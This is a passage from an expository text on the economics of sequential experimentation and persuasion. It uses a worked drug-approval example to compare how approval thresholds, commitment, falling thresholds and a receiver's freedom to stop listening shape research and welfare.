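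In the drug example, with the same research cost as before and 5% discounting, the company gives up at about 0.32 and the receiver approves at about 0.90. The drug starts at 0.30, so the company never begins the trial. With 10% discounting, the thresholds are about 0.28 and 0.85, so the company begins the trial, but only about 3 drugs in 100 win approval. Because the receiver can hold out for more evidence, the company does little or no research, and this problem worsens as the receiver becomes more patient.

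Che and colleagues point out that this outcome also depends on the company being unable to pause its research without abandoning the project, which is why the receiver can push it so far. They show that if the company could pause, many different outcomes would be possible in equilibrium.

### Why a receiver that can commit asks for less

Suppose the receiver announces its threshold first and everyone believes it. The receiver does better by announcing a threshold slightly below the no-commitment one.

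The no-commitment threshold is the receiver's best choice for a given abandonment threshold, so lowering it slightly while the abandonment threshold stays fixed barely reduces the receiver's payoff. But the company responds to the easier target by continuing longer with unpromising drugs. This benefits the receiver, which gets the results free and would like the company never to give up. Henry and Ottaviani describe the loss as second-order and the gain as first-order, so the gain is larger if the cut in the threshold is small enough.

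We can separate the two effects by considering a larger cut in the threshold in the drug example, without discounting. With a threshold of 0.80, the company gives up when the belief drops to 0.22, and the receiver's expected payoff is 0.086 per drug. Lowering the threshold to 0.72 would reduce the payoff to 0.073 if the company still gave up at 0.22. But the company responds by persisting until the belief drops to 0.17, which raises the payoff to 0.101.

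The threshold the receiver announces never falls as low as the myopic cutoff, where the receiver would gain nothing from any approval. It lies between the thresholds of the other two regimes and depends on the prior. In the example, the receiver's best threshold is about 0.64 for a drug with a prior of 0.2, 0.72 for a prior of 0.3, and about 0.78 for a prior of 0.4. It rises because a more promising drug is likely to reach a high threshold anyway, so the receiver gives up more by lowering the threshold and encourages less additional research.

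This also explains why the receiver has to be able to bind itself. Suppose it announces an approval threshold of 0.72 when its belief in a drug is 0.3, and good results then raise that belief to 0.4. If it could choose again, it would set the threshold at 0.78. And when the belief reaches 0.72, it would rather not approve yet. A company that expects the receiver to go back on its announcement will behave as if the receiver had made no commitment.

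McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, gives a reason to think that a drug regulator can keep such a promise. The FDA considers many drugs, and if it broke its word on one, companies could stop trusting its announcements when they decide how to test the next. It would then gain extra evidence on one drug in the short term but lose research on many others. The argument is weaker for a receiver that rarely makes such decisions, like a firm deciding whether to buy a single new technology.

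### What each threshold delivers

The table shows the drug example at different approval thresholds, again without discounting and with a cost ratio $2c/\kappa^2$ of 0.281. The company's choices and payoffs come from the formulas in the previous section. The receiver's payoff at a threshold $S$ is the chance of approval times $2S-1$.

| Approval threshold | Company gives up at | Probability of approval | Good drugs lost | Bad drugs approved | Receiver's payoff | Company's payoff |
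|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 17% | 36% | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 28% | 21% | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 42% | 11% | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 45% | 9% | 0.101 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 62% | 4% | 0.086 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | never starts | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The first row is informer authority, and 0.72 is the receiver's best announcement. The receiver's payoff changes little near that point, so a receiver that isn't sure of the company's costs loses little by announcing 0.70 or 0.75. Going much higher is dangerous, because at 0.90 the company does no research and the receiver approves nothing. That leaves the receiver no better off than at 0.50, where it makes many bad approvals.

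Even at its best threshold, the receiver fails to approve 45% of good drugs. If research were free, it could find and approve all of them. Its payoff of 0.101 is about a third of the 0.30 it would get from a fully revealing trial.

The two kinds of error always move in opposite directions in the table, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that this holds generally. If $S$ is the approval threshold and $s$ the abandonment threshold, then

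$$S_{\text{authority}} \le S_{\text{commitment}} \le S_{\text{no commitment}}, \qquad s_{\text{authority}} \le s_{\text{commitment}} \le s_{\text{no commitment}}.$$

False positives are therefore most common under informer authority, less common under evaluator commitment, and least common under no commitment. False negatives follow the reverse order. A rule that approves fewer bad drugs thus loses more good ones, because the company abandons them before applying for approval. Counting only rejected applications would miss these losses.

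### Which regime is best overall

Evaluator commitment is at least as good for both sides as no commitment. The receiver cannot lose from it, because it could always announce the threshold it would have used anyway. The sender gains because the receiver announces a lower threshold than that. In the drug example with 5% discounting, both sides get zero without commitment, so any announcement that gets the trial started and leaves the receiver with a gain is better for both.

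The receiver prefers evaluator commitment, while the company prefers informer authority. Henry and Ottaviani compare the two arrangements by the sum of both sides' payoffs, net of research costs. Their benchmark is a planner who controls both the research and the decision and maximises this sum.

When research is free and nobody discounts the future, commitment by the receiver gives the best outcome. The company never gives up on a drug, so the receiver can demand certainty without losing anything. The receiver approves all the good drugs and none of the bad ones, as the planner would. Informer authority gives the one-shot solution, in which the receiver approves as many bad drugs as good ones.

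Two effects work against this ranking when research is costly. The first is that the company abandons some good drugs. It ignores the receiver's gain from an approval when deciding whether to continue research, so whenever the receiver stands to gain, it stops earlier than the planner would. A stricter approval threshold makes it stop even earlier. This problem is smallest under informer authority.

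The second force concerns the approval threshold. The planner counts the company's benefit from approval and the money saved by ending the trial, while the receiver counts neither. The planner therefore accepts weaker evidence as research costs rise, and above some cost its threshold is below even the receiver's myopic cutoff. At those costs, every regime approves too few drugs by the planner's standard, and informer authority comes closest to the planner on both kinds of error.

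Delay has a similar effect. Henry and Ottaviani show that if the discount rate is high enough, informer authority gives the larger total at any research cost. They also show that the result holds even if the receiver doesn't keep to a fixed threshold. A receiver that may lower its threshold as bad news comes in still never goes below the myopic cutoff, so informer authority remains closer to the planner's choice when costs are high.

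To see where the ranking changes, we need to put the company's and the receiver's payoffs in the same unit. Suppose approval is worth 0.5 to the company, half of what the receiver gains from a good drug. We also halve the research cost so that the company makes the same choices as in the table above. The total is then the receiver's payoff plus half of the company's payoff in that table. This total is about 0.17 at a threshold of 0.50 and about 0.14 at 0.72, so it is higher under informer authority.

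The next table repeats the comparison for other costs, with the cost ratio always measured relative to the company's benefit.

| Cost ratio | Receiver's best threshold | Total under informer authority | Total under evaluator commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.021 | above 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.117 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.281 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.889 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

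The ranking changes at a cost ratio of about 0.12, which, with time scaled as before, means that a year of research costs about 6% of the value of approval. From there up to a ratio of about 0.34, or 17% a year, informer authority still leads to too many bad drugs being approved by the planner's standard, but it makes up for this by losing fewer good ones. Above 0.34, it does better on both counts. At the cost in our example, the planner would give up at about 0.10 and approve at about 0.55, for a total of 0.176. Informer authority, with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.50, achieves almost all of that total.

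### Counting the company's profit

The case for informer authority depends on the company's payoff. In the example, the receiver gets nothing under informer authority, and the total payoff of 0.17 is all company profit, net of research costs. Under commitment, the total is lower, at 0.14, but the receiver gets 0.10 of it.

The conclusion therefore depends on how much weight profit deserves. If a dollar of the company's net profit counts for less than about 75 cents of benefit to patients, evaluator commitment is better at this research cost. Someone might discount profit this way because it goes to foreign shareholders, or because patients pay for it through high prices. Henry and Ottaviani also analyse prices and a regulator that maximises total welfare, and the price then affects which regime is best.

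If the company's profit from approval rises to 1, it exactly cancels the harm to patients from a bad drug. The planner then loses nothing from a bad approval and gains 2 from a good one, so it would approve every drug without a trial, for a total payoff of 0.6. Even with a profit of 0.5, approving everything untested yields 0.10, which is more than either regime achieves in the last row of the table above. Few people would accept this as a reason to abolish drug trials, which suggests that the sum of payoffs is a poor guide when the sender's stake is large compared with the harm a bad approval can do.

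*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures social utility as the benefit to society from an approval, minus any subsidy the regulator pays. It leaves out the developer's profit and research spending. By a measure like this, there is little reason to favor informer authority, but the problem of abandoned research remains because the developer still decides when to stop.

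Artola Velasco and colleagues propose paying the developer to continue instead of lowering the standard. The regulator keeps a fixed statistical test, which limits how often an ineffective product passes, and promises to reimburse a share of the trial costs if the product is approved. In simulations based on antibiotic development, sequential trials with this subsidy raised social utility by more than 35% compared with standard non-sequential trials. That figure combines the effects of the subsidy and of testing in stages. The model also assumes that every approval benefits society equally, and relies on the test to keep bad approvals rare. Still, the proposal shows that leniency is the receiver's best way to encourage research in Henry and Ottaviani's model partly because the receiver in that model cannot offer money.

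### A company that loses from bad drugs

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company gains as much from a bad drug as from a good one. They defend this assumption by noting that pharmaceutical companies are largely shielded from liability unless they misrepresent their evidence. Some liability might make informer authority more attractive, since it would give the company its own reason to keep bad drugs off the market.

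In the drug example, moderate liability instead reduces research. Suppose the company gains 1 from a good drug and loses 0.5 from a bad one, so approval at a belief of 0.5 is worth only 0.25 to the company. It still applies as soon as the belief reaches 0.5, because further testing would cost more than it would save by preventing bad approvals. But the company has less to gain from research, so it gives up when the belief falls to 0.22 instead of 0.10. Approvals fall from 50 drugs in 100 to about 28, and half of the approved drugs are still bad. The receiver still gains nothing, and more good drugs are lost. The company collects more evidence than the receiver's minimum only when its loss from a bad drug exceeds about 0.54.

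Losses on the company's side can also lead the receiver to use commitment to discourage research. In Henry and Ottaviani's 2014 draft, both sides lose from a bad approval and research is costly to both. The company may then test an unpromising drug for longer than the receiver would like. The receiver can approve the drug at once but can't force the company to abandon it, so it can end up with a negative payoff. For a drug with a low prior, it therefore commits to an approval threshold so high that the company doesn't start testing.

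In this version, a stricter threshold helps the receiver at the company's expense, so commitment is no longer necessarily better for both sides. The leniency result in the 2019 paper arises because the receiver bears none of the research cost, so it may not apply to a regulator that cares about the patients in failed trials. *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022) covers both liability and withdrawal after approval, which gives the regulator another way to deal with bad drugs.

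### Evidence that only the company sees

All three regimes assume that research results are public, but this assumption may matter less than it seems under informer authority. Arieli and Stewart show that, under general conditions, a sender who can hide results but not forge them can still get the full one-shot persuasion payoff, and that the strategy for doing so is relatively simple when the sender wants approval regardless of the truth. The receiver accounts for the selection when interpreting the evidence. However, their sender can design its experiments freely, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a company that pays for every month of an ordinary trial.

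The other two regimes rely more heavily on public results. A receiver that has announced a threshold of 0.72 needs to know whether the evidence has reached it. If the company can leave out unfavorable results, the same report could mean different things depending on how much research the company might have hidden, so the receiver has to work out how strong the reported evidence is.

The commitment result can also change direction if the sender knows its own quality from the start. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies an applicant who knows how good it is and makes an effort to produce a high score, like a student preparing for an admissions test. This effort is easier for better applicants. The receiver sees a noisy version of the score and approves if it is high enough.

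A more precise test helps the receiver up to a point, beyond which more precision hurts the receiver. When the test has little noise, applicants just below the acceptable quality can be confident that they will pass if they make the effort, so more of them do both. Si and Zhou find that this problem disappears if the receiver can commit to an approval standard in advance. The receiver then sets a high standard, so greater precision draws extra effort only from applicants who deserve approval.

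A receiver who can commit in advance is thus lenient toward Henry and Ottaviani's company and strict toward Si and Zhou's applicant. The company's research gives the receiver new information, so the receiver wants it to continue. The applicant's effort reveals quality only through who chooses to make it, so the receiver wants to deter weaker applicants from imitating better ones. Drug trials have elements of both, because a company often knows something about its drug before the first patient enrols. A regulator that lowered its threshold to encourage research might also attract companies that have private reasons to doubt their drugs.

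### The company's freedom to quit

In the regimes discussed so far, either the company takes all the gains, or the receiver gets more but much research is lost. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose a compromise in which the regulator sets a minimum for the trial's expected welfare, measured before the trial begins. The company may then choose any trial design and stopping rule that together meet this minimum.

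For this, the regulator only has to evaluate the proposed plan. It doesn't need to know the company's costs or profits, as it would to calculate the best threshold in Henry and Ottaviani's model. Adusumilli and Vemulapati see this as a practical advantage, since companies have reason to exaggerate their costs and the law often requires regulators to treat all applicants alike. They recommend basing the minimum on the welfare the regulator would expect if the company could only run a conventional randomised trial, and they show how to calibrate it with data from past trials. They add that the exact level depends partly on the weight the regulator gives to the company's profits, so the disagreement about counting profit applies here too.

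The rule does surprisingly well in the drug example. Suppose the minimum is 0.101, which is what the receiver gets by announcing a threshold of 0.72. The company's best plan that meets it is to give up at about 0.10 and apply at about 0.635.

| Regime | Company gives up at | Approval at | Receiver's payoff | Company's payoff | Total, if approval is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
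| Evaluator commitment | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Welfare minimum | 0.10 | 0.635 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The receiver does as well as under evaluator commitment, the company does considerably better, and their combined payoff is nearly the same as under informer authority. This removes most of the conflict between the two regimes, so it matters much less how much weight the company's profit is given.

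This works because the company has to carry out the plan it proposed. Left to itself, a company facing a threshold of 0.635 would give up at about 0.14. The plan requires it to continue to 0.10, although by then the research costs more than the company can expect to gain. Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume that the company can fully commit to its design, and in their setting the regulator approves the design before the trial starts. If the company could stop the trial early, the plan would no longer deliver the intended welfare.

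The same freedom to quit determines what kind of rule the receiver should announce. McClellan proves that if the company can quit only before the research starts, a fixed pair of thresholds is optimal for the receiver. But real companies can stop a trial at any time. If a company is about to quit and the receiver won't change its announced threshold, the receiver loses a project that both sides might still gain from continuing.

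## Should the approval threshold change as evidence comes in?

In the drug example, a company facing the receiver's best fixed threshold of 0.72 quits when the belief falls to about 0.17, although it would continue if the threshold were lower. McClellan derives the receiver's best approval rule when the receiver can commit to any rule, including one that changes with the evidence, and the company can quit at any time. Both sides start with the same information and see every result.

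### Cutting the threshold once

McClellan's case against fixed thresholds compares two rules. Suppose one receiver keeps its threshold at 0.72 whatever happens. Another also starts at 0.72, but if the belief falls to 0.17 first, it permanently cuts the threshold to 0.60. The two receivers treat a drug identically if the belief reaches 0.72 before 0.17, which, without discounting, happens for 23 drugs in 100.

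For the other 77, the fixed threshold gives the receiver nothing, because the company quits. If the receiver cuts the threshold to 0.60, the company quits only if the belief falls to 0.13, and for about 7 of the 77 drugs the belief recovers enough to win approval. Of those 7, 60% are good, so the receiver gains on balance. Its expected payoff rises from 0.101 to 0.116 per drug.

The same argument rules out any fixed threshold above the myopic cutoff of 0.5, because the receiver can always choose a lower one that is still above the cutoff. The company can't aim for bad results to get the threshold lowered, because it doesn't control what the trial finds.

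A regulator could make such a cut without announcing a new threshold. McClellan suggests that the regulator could let a company run a second trial after a failed one and apply the same standard to both. If belief in a drug starts at 0.3, it needs a net gain of about 1.8 in log-odds to reach 0.72. If the first trial ends with belief at 0.17 and the second requires the same gain, the regulator approves the drug at a belief of only about 0.55.

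### The optimal rule

After the cut to 0.60, the company is about to quit again at 0.13, and the receiver could cut again. McClellan proves that the best rule replaces these occasional large cuts with a gradual decline. Let $p_t$ be the current belief and $m_t$ the lowest belief so far. Let $\bar S(m)$ be the fixed threshold that would make the company quit at exactly $m$. For example, a company facing a threshold of 0.5 quits at 0.10 if there is no discounting, so $\bar S(0.10) = 0.5$. The approval threshold at time $t$ is then

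$$S_t = \min\{S_1,\ \bar S(m_t)\}.$$

The receiver approves when the belief $p_t$ reaches the threshold $S_t$ and rejects when $p_t$ falls to a fixed rejection point. The threshold starts at $S_1$ and stays there until the belief falls so low that the company would quit if the threshold never changed. From then on, each new low in the belief lowers the threshold by just enough to keep the company working. The threshold never rises because it depends on the lowest belief so far, which can't rise.

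The table applies the rule to the drug example with a discount rate of 10% a year.

| Lowest belief so far | Approval threshold | Bad drugs among those approved at this threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 or higher | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 37% |
| 0.11 | 0.50, and the receiver rejects | – |

Suppose the drug starts at a belief of 0.30 and good early results raise it to 0.50. The threshold is still 0.87. Several bad months then lower the belief to 0.20. The receiver begins to lower the threshold when the belief falls below 0.29, and has lowered it to 0.74 by the time the belief reaches 0.20. The threshold stays at 0.74 while the belief recovers to 0.45 and falls back to 0.20. The belief then reaches a new low of 0.15, which brings the threshold down to 0.63. The receiver now approves the drug if the belief rises to 0.63, and the project ends if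 the belief falls to about 0.11 first.

At each new low, the company is indifferent between continuing and quitting. Knowing that further bad results would bring further cuts doesn't make it more eager to continue, because by the time each cut arrives, the company is more pessimistic about the drug, and the cut only just makes up for that.

In the example, the rejection point comes when the approval threshold has fallen to the receiver's myopic cutoff. If the threshold fell further, the receiver would approve drugs it expects to do harm. The last approval threshold and the rejection point equal the two thresholds under informer authority, so the receiver gives up all its bargaining power, but only for drugs that have done very badly.

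Research can end sooner under other assumptions. If the receiver also pays part of the cost of research, it may reject before its threshold reaches the cutoff. In McClellan's 2017 draft, the company may also lose from a bad approval. It then won't continue, whatever the threshold, once the belief falls below the level at which it would quit if it also made the approval decision. But the threshold can still fall during the research even if both sides get the same payoffs from approval, because the company pays for research and the receiver doesn't.

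### Why the receiver waits before cutting

The receiver could encourage the company in many other ways, such as cutting the threshold sharply early and raising it later, or lowering it steadily over time. The reason it doesn't is clearest when the company can quit only before the research starts. In that case, a fixed pair of thresholds is best.

The receiver then only has to make the whole project worthwhile for the company on average, so it maximises a weighted sum of its own payoff and the company's. A single decision maker with mixed preferences would face the same problem, so Wald's solution applies. McClellan's *Supplement to "Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms"* (2022) gives the proof.

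A receiver that has to offer the company something therefore prefers to do so with a constant threshold. When the company can quit at any time, the receiver changes the threshold only when the company would otherwise quit, and then holds the new threshold until the company would quit again. McClellan calls this a smoothing intuition.

The receiver's own impatience determines how long the first threshold lasts. In the example with 10% discounting, the receiver starts at 0.87 because waiting for stronger evidence would delay good drugs too much. Without discounting, the receiver starts at the highest threshold the company will accept, which is 0.90 for a prior of 0.3, and begins lowering it at the first bad result.

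The next table compares the rules without discounting, at the research cost used earlier.

| Rule | Drugs approved, of 100 | Good drugs lost | Bad drugs approved | Receiver's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold, 0.72 | 23 | 45% | 9% | 0.101 | 0.08 |
| One cut, from 0.72 to 0.60 | 30 | 30% | 13% | 0.116 | 0.09 |
| Optimal falling threshold | 31 | 23% | 11% | 0.152 | 0 |
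| Company can't quit once it starts | 32 | 20% | 11% | 0.159 | 0 |

The falling threshold raises the receiver's payoff by half, bringing it close to what the receiver could achieve if the company could not quit. In that case, the receiver would approve at 0.75 and reject at 0.09. So the company's freedom to quit lowers the receiver's payoff only a little, as long as the receiver can respond to it.

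A falling threshold leaves the company with nothing, because the receiver no longer has to be lenient from the start. It can demand strong evidence at first and be lenient only with the drugs that need it. The company wins more approvals than at 0.72 but spends twice as much on research, and the two cancel out. According to McClellan's draft, the cuts in the threshold don't raise the company's expected payoff at the start, because the company would do just as well to quit whenever one occurs.

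If approval is worth 0.5 to the company, as in the earlier welfare comparison, the falling threshold raises the combined payoff from 0.14 with the best fixed threshold to 0.15, still below the 0.17 under informer authority. Henry and Ottaviani restrict their receiver to fixed thresholds because they want to compare simple and realistic institutions. They also conclude that lifting this restriction leaves their main welfare result intact.

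### How the proof works

The receiver's rule is hard to design because it has to make every possible plan to quit unattractive to the company, and there are infinitely many such plans. The usual method in contract theory is to track the payoff the company can still expect. Here the receiver would also have to track the belief, which leads to a partial differential equation that is hard to analyse.

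McClellan instead starts with an easier problem, in which the company can only use plans of the form "quit when the evidence first falls to level $x$", for a finite list of levels $x$. The receiver then has fewer constraints to satisfy, so its best payoff is at least as high as in the real problem.

Each remaining constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how much the constraint lowers the receiver's payoff. The multipliers turn the problem into that of a single decision maker whose preferences change only when the evidence reaches a listed level for the first time. Between these changes, the problem does not depend on the past, so a constant threshold is best. The optimal threshold therefore falls in steps, one each time the evidence drops to a new level at which the company is ready to quit.

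McClellan then shows that the company's expected payoff is zero at each of these levels, whatever path the evidence took to get there. This zero-payoff condition determines the height of each step. Once the company is ready to quit at one level, it is also ready to quit at every lower level on the list. As the list becomes finer, the staircase turns into the continuous decline described above.

The easier problem includes only plans to quit at a fixed level, and the company's best plan is not always one of these. For example, if the receiver promised to decide on a set date, the company would become quicker to quit as the date approached. But under the limiting rule, the company's expected payoff from continuing is never negative before the receiver decides, so it cannot gain by quitting early. The rule that solves the easier problem therefore also solves the real one.

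McClellan's supplement extends the result to payoffs that depend on the belief in more complicated ways. For example, doctors may prescribe an approved drug more widely if the evidence for it is stronger, which affects the payoffs of both the company and the receiver.

### Late approvals and the prior

With a fixed threshold of 0.72, 28% of approved drugs are bad, whether approval takes six months or six years. With a falling threshold, the risk depends on how low the belief that the drug is good fell during research. A drug approved quickly has usually met a high threshold, because that belief can't have stayed low for long. A drug approved after years is more likely to have hit new lows and been approved on weaker evidence. McClellan's model therefore predicts that drugs approved after long research are more often bad, which researchers can compare with data on real approval times.

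A rising error rate can have causes other than a receiver lowering its threshold. McClellan notes that Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) found a similar pattern for a single decision maker when quality can take a continuous range of values, but not when it can take only two. Real drugs vary in how well they work, so a rising error rate wouldn't by itself prove that a regulator was trying to keep companies from quitting.

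McClellan also proves that the optimal falling-threshold rule, written in terms of beliefs, is the same for every prior, so the first table above applies to all drugs with the same costs and payoffs. The best fixed threshold does depend on the prior, because a single level has to suit both drugs that do well and drugs that do badly, and the prior affects how likely each outcome is. The optimal rule adjusts the threshold as results come in, so it doesn't have to weigh those outcomes in advance.

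The prior still matters in one way, because it is the initial value of the lowest belief so far. With 10% discounting, a drug with a prior of 0.2 has a threshold of 0.74. If the belief about it rises to 0.3, the threshold stays at 0.74, while a new drug with a prior of 0.3 has a threshold of 0.87. If a drug has a prior of 0.4 and the belief about it falls to 0.3 for the first time, the receiver treats it exactly like the new drug with a prior of 0.3.

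### Would the receiver keep its promise?

In the path traced above, the receiver lowered its threshold to 0.63 when the drug was at 0.15. Once the drug has recovered to 0.63, the receiver no longer needs to encourage the company and would rather see more evidence. If the company expects the receiver to raise the threshold again, it will quit at the low point despite the cut.

McClellan replies that the same outcome can occur in equilibrium without any commitment. In the supplement's version of the model, the company can pause its research at no cost and resume later, and the receiver can approve at any time, including during a pause. The company continues its research until the belief reaches the optimal rule's threshold, then stops. The receiver expects no more evidence, and because the belief is above the receiver's myopic cutoff, it does best to approve at once. It would prefer more research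 but can't get it by waiting.

The company has no reason to resume either, since it expects approval at any moment and more research would only cost money. It also can't get an early approval by pausing before the belief reaches the threshold, because the receiver would expect it to restart immediately and would wait. The receiver doesn't want to approve early, since otherwise a lower threshold would have made both sides better off and the optimal rule would have included it.

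The falling threshold requires that the company can pause and that both sides take into account how bad the evidence once was. McClellan's draft also considers companies that can only quit for good, and there it assumes that both sides look only at the current belief. If the receiver can't approve a drug after the company quits, the approval threshold stays fixed at a level above the myopic cutoff, as in Henry and Ottaviani's no-commitment regime. If the receiver can, the company quits as soon as the belief reaches 0.5 and the receiver approves, which is the informer-authority outcome.

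It also needs them to expect this particular equilibrium. The draft shows that other equilibria have the same form but start from a lower threshold, which is better for the company and worse for the receiver. In each of them, no change of plan at any stage could help one side without hurting the other, so they would have no reason to renegotiate. A receiver without commitment can therefore do as well as one with it, but only if the company also expects the highest of these starting thresholds. When the company has private information about its drug, even this is not enough, and the receiver needs commitment to carry out the optimal rule.

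## What if the receiver can stop listening at any moment?

A drug regulator loses little or nothing by waiting while a company runs its trials. A customer listening to a sales pitch, however, gives up time and can buy the product or walk out at any point. Che and colleagues model the customer's situation, assuming that the sender can't commit to later experiments and the receiver can't commit to hearing the sender out.

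We can keep the numbers from the drug example if the receiver is a hospital deciding whether to adopt the drug. Its payoff is now 1 if it approves a good drug or rejects a bad one, and 0 otherwise, so its myopic cutoff is still 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, rejecting the drug immediately gives the hospital an expected payoff of 0.7, so it benefits from listening only if it expects more than 0.7 from doing so.

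At every moment, the company either experiments, which costs each side $c$ per year, or pauses, which costs nothing. The receiver sees the experiment and its result, and then approves, rejects or waits. The receiver's $c$ is its listening cost. Che and colleagues set the two costs equal only for convenience, since what matters is the size of each side's stake relative to its own cost.

### Evidence that arrives in jumps

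In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the belief moves in tiny steps and the company only decides when to stop. Here the evidence comes as occasional pieces of news, and the company chooses what kind of news to look for. It can look for news that would move the belief from its current level $p$ to any other level $q$, and such news arrives at the rate

$$\lambda\,\frac{p(1-p)}{|q-p|}.$$

$\lambda$ measures how fast research can go. We set it to 1 per year, so a search for proof that a drug is bad takes a year on average if the drug is bad, and never finds any if it is good.

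Weaker news arrives sooner. When the belief that the drug is good is 0.3, proof that it is good arrives at a rate of 0.3 per year. News that would raise the belief to 0.6 arrives at a rate of 0.7, and news that would raise it to 0.5 at a rate of 1.05. The company gets weaker news by diluting the proof with false alarms. To aim for a belief of 0.5, it uses a signal that arrives at a rate of 1.75 per year if the drug is good and 0.75 if it is bad.

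The belief also changes when no news arrives. It slowly falls if the company is looking for good news and slowly rises if the company is looking for bad news. The speed of this drift doesn't depend on how strong the news would have been, because stronger news is more revealing but also rarer.

### Why copying the one-shot solution fails

The company can reproduce the one-shot solution by looking for proof that the drug is bad and stopping when the belief reaches 0.5. With each year that passes without such proof, the odds that the drug is good grow by a factor of $e$. They start at 3/7 and have to reach 1, which takes $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, years. All good drugs survive the search, and a bad drug survives with probability $e^{-\ln(7/3)} = 3/7$, the same as in the one-shot solution.

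The receiver, however, has no reason to listen. The one-shot solution gives it an expected payoff of 0.7, the same as rejecting at once, so with any listening cost it rejects the drug at the start. Che and colleagues note that other ways of producing the same final beliefs wouldn't help, because the receiver would still gain nothing from the information.

### An equilibrium in which nobody listens

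Suppose the company expects the receiver to decide immediately, rejecting below 0.5 and approving otherwise. If the receiver's belief is 0.3, the company has only an instant to change the receiver's mind. It will look for news that raises the belief to exactly 0.5, because the weakest news that would change the decision is the most likely to arrive in time.

But such news has no value to the receiver, because at 0.5 the receiver is indifferent between approving and rejecting. It expects nothing better from the company, so it rejects the drug without waiting, and each side's pessimism about the other is justified.

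Che and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists at any positive cost. Under informer authority, the company's payoff approaches 0.6 as research becomes cheap, but here it can remain at zero.

In continuous time, an experiment that lasts only an instant has no chance of succeeding, so the company's plan for that instant doesn't affect its payoff. In their proof, Che and colleagues therefore require the company to plan as if it had a very short but positive time left. This excludes equilibria in which the receiver leaves only because the company never tries to persuade it.

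### Why expecting more evidence can be self-fulfilling

The company could get the receiver to listen if it could promise to continue past a belief of 0.5. Suppose it looks for proof that the drug is bad until the belief reaches 0.6. The odds must rise from 3/7 to 3/2, which takes $\ln 3.5$, or about 1.25 years. A bad drug survives that long with probability 2/7. Out of 100 drugs, the receiver approves all 30 good ones and 20 of the 70 bad ones. It makes 80 correct decisions instead of 70, a gain of 0.10 per drug.

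To find the cost, we need the average length of the search. It lasts the full 1.25 years for a good drug. For a bad drug it often ends early, and the average is 5/7 of a year. Overall, the search takes

$$0.3\times 1.253 + 0.7\times 0.714 \approx 0.876$$

years. The receiver does better to listen than to reject at once if $0.876\,c$ is less than 0.10, so $c$ must be below about 0.114. For other values of $\lambda$, the same limit applies to $c/\lambda$. The table repeats the calculation for other approval thresholds.

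| Search continues until | Drugs approved, of 100 | Receiver's gain before listening costs | Average length in years | Receiver listens to the end if $c/\lambda$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 0.055 | 0.77 | 0.071 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.88 | 0.114 |
| 0.70 | 43 | 0.171 | 1.08 | 0.159 |
| 0.80 | 38 | 0.225 | 1.30 | 0.174 |
| 0.90 | 33 | 0.267 | 1.58 | 0.100 |

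The limit is lower in the last row because the receiver can also approve early. At a belief of 0.9, further search would reveal a bad drug at a rate of only 0.1 per year, so a receiver with a cost above 0.1 would approve before the belief reached 0.9.

The remaining problem is that the company can't promise to go on to 0.6. Once the belief reaches 0.5, the company would like to stop and get approval, as it does under informer authority. Che and colleagues show that it may continue anyway because of what the receiver expects.

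Suppose that both sides expect the search to continue to 0.6, that $c$ is 0.05, and that the belief has just reached 0.5. If the company pauses, the receiver expects the search to resume soon, so it waits instead of approving. The remaining evidence is worth waiting for. Of every 100 drugs at this stage, the rest of the search would expose about 17 bad ones, for a gain of 0.17, and listening would cost the receiver less than 0.02. The company therefore gains nothing by pausing. If it continues, it gets approval with probability 0.5/0.6, or 83%, at a cost of less than 0.02. So it continues, as the receiver expected.

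Che and colleagues call this the power of beliefs. In the Markov perfect equilibria they study, both sides' behavior depends only on the current belief about the drug, so the receiver isn't punishing the company for pausing and doesn't need to remember that it did. Arieli and Stewart also reach the one-shot outcome without commitment, but they need an action that the receiver can use as punishment when the sender may be withholding evidence, such as rejection if the sender wants approval.

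### The range of possible outcomes

The same argument works for any approval threshold between 0.5 and 1, not only 0.6, if $c/\lambda$ is low enough. When $c/\lambda$ is 0.05, for example, listening is worthwhile at a prior of 0.3 if the threshold is at least about 0.53. When it is 0.01, a threshold of 0.506 is enough, and the company wins approval 59% of the time, almost as often as in the one-shot solution.

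Che and colleagues' main result is that, as the cost vanishes, the equilibria cover the full range from the one-shot solution to full revelation. They describe this as similar to a folk theorem, a type of result showing that repeated games between patient players can have a great many equilibria. If approval is worth 1 to the company, its payoff with a threshold of $S$ approaches $0.3/S$, and the receiver's gain over rejecting at once approaches $0.6 - 0.3/S$. The company's payoff can therefore be anything between 0.3 and 0.6, and the receiver's gain anything between 0 and 0.3.

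In this example, the company's and the receiver's payoffs add up to 0.6 at any threshold, because each additional bad approval raises the company's payoff by 1 and lowers the receiver's by 1. The threshold only determines how they divide the total. In the equilibrium where nobody listens, the total is zero.

In any equilibrium of this kind, the company gets either nothing or, when costs are small, about 0.3 (the payoff from full revelation) or more. This is because, if the receiver is willing to listen at all, the company can divide its effort equally between looking for proof that the drug is good and proof that it is bad. One or the other arrives after two years on average, and the receiver approves if the drug is good. This guarantees the company at least $0.3 - 2c$.

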